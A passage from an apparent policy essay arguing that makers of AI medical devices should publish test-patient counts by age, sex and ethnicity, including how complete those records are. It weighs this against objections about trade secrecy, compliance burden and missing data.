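The same insert does break down the results by scanner make. Sensitivity was between 65% and 69% for all four makes, but the average number of false alarms per patient ranged from 1.3 with Canon to 2.9 with Siemens. The inserts for two other products also give results by make. These companies were evidently willing to publish results by type of scanner, but not by type of patient. They may not have had the patients' details, or may have thought that buyers would care more about the scanner. None of the three inserts appears to give the number of cases for each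 make, so readers can't judge how precise those results are either.

### The manufacturers' case

One reason companies don't publish more is commercial secrecy. Good medical data are expensive, and knowing the size of a training set or which hospitals supplied it could help a competitor. The FDA's draft allows for this by excluding trade secrets from the public summary.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the names of their data suppliers secret, but a weak one for withholding a table of patients by age and sex. Knowing that 1,732 of 2,596 patients were women would not help a competitor rebuild a model or find the hospital that supplied the images. The FDA's example already gives the total number of test patients and how many true and false results the device produced. Splitting those numbers by sex would reveal little more about the product, but would let readers calculate its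 sensitivity for women and pool it with results from other studies. A company could label its hospitals with letters and hide very small counts under the same privacy rules that researchers use.

The total size of a training set may deserve more protection from disclosure than the composition of the test data. A regulator could then require full counts for the test data, which matter most for judging accuracy in a group. For the training data, it could require only the percentage of patients whose group is known and each group's share. Readers could still see that ethnicity was known for, say, 40% of the training patients. The regulator would need the names of the data sources, even if the public did not get them, to catch data of unknown origin like the stroke and diabetes datasets on Kaggle.

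Another objection is that such requirements are burdensome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. Its comments are about regulating generative AI devices in general and do not single out tables of patient counts. The concern still applies to small companies that must assemble evidence from many hospitals, especially if each country requires a different table.

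How much extra work it takes to publish patient counts depends on what data the company already has. Anyone who follows the FDA's draft guidance must already count patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, so publishing those counts adds almost no work. Collecting ethnicity from patients who were never asked would take much longer, and a rule requiring complete data could keep a useful device off the market for years. Requiring only an honest count would avoid that delay, because a company without the data could report zero patients with recorded ethnicity.

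The same distinction answers the objection that companies often buy data with no attributes attached. A buyer cannot recover ethnicity data that the hospital never recorded, or that it removed before the sale, but the buyer can report 0% coverage and explain why. The FDA's draft already asks for an explanation in the submission. Companies could also ask for totals when they buy, since a hospital that cannot release each patient's ethnicity may still be able to provide them. Totals alone would not let the company measure accuracy by ethnicity.

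Honest reporting can make a product look worse. Suppose one company states that it knows the ethnicity of 40% of its test patients, and a competitor with the same coverage reports only the percentage in each ethnic group. A hospital comparing the two may prefer the second product because its data appear complete. Neither company gains by disclosing its coverage first, so regulators have good reason to require the same table from every company.

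A requirement could also backfire if regulators treated low coverage as a failure. Companies might then drop patients with missing values, as in the FDA's example, and report 100% coverage. To prevent this, the table would have to show how many patients were excluded for each missing attribute. A company that started with 40,000 patients and tested its device on 25,000 would have to account for the other 15,000.
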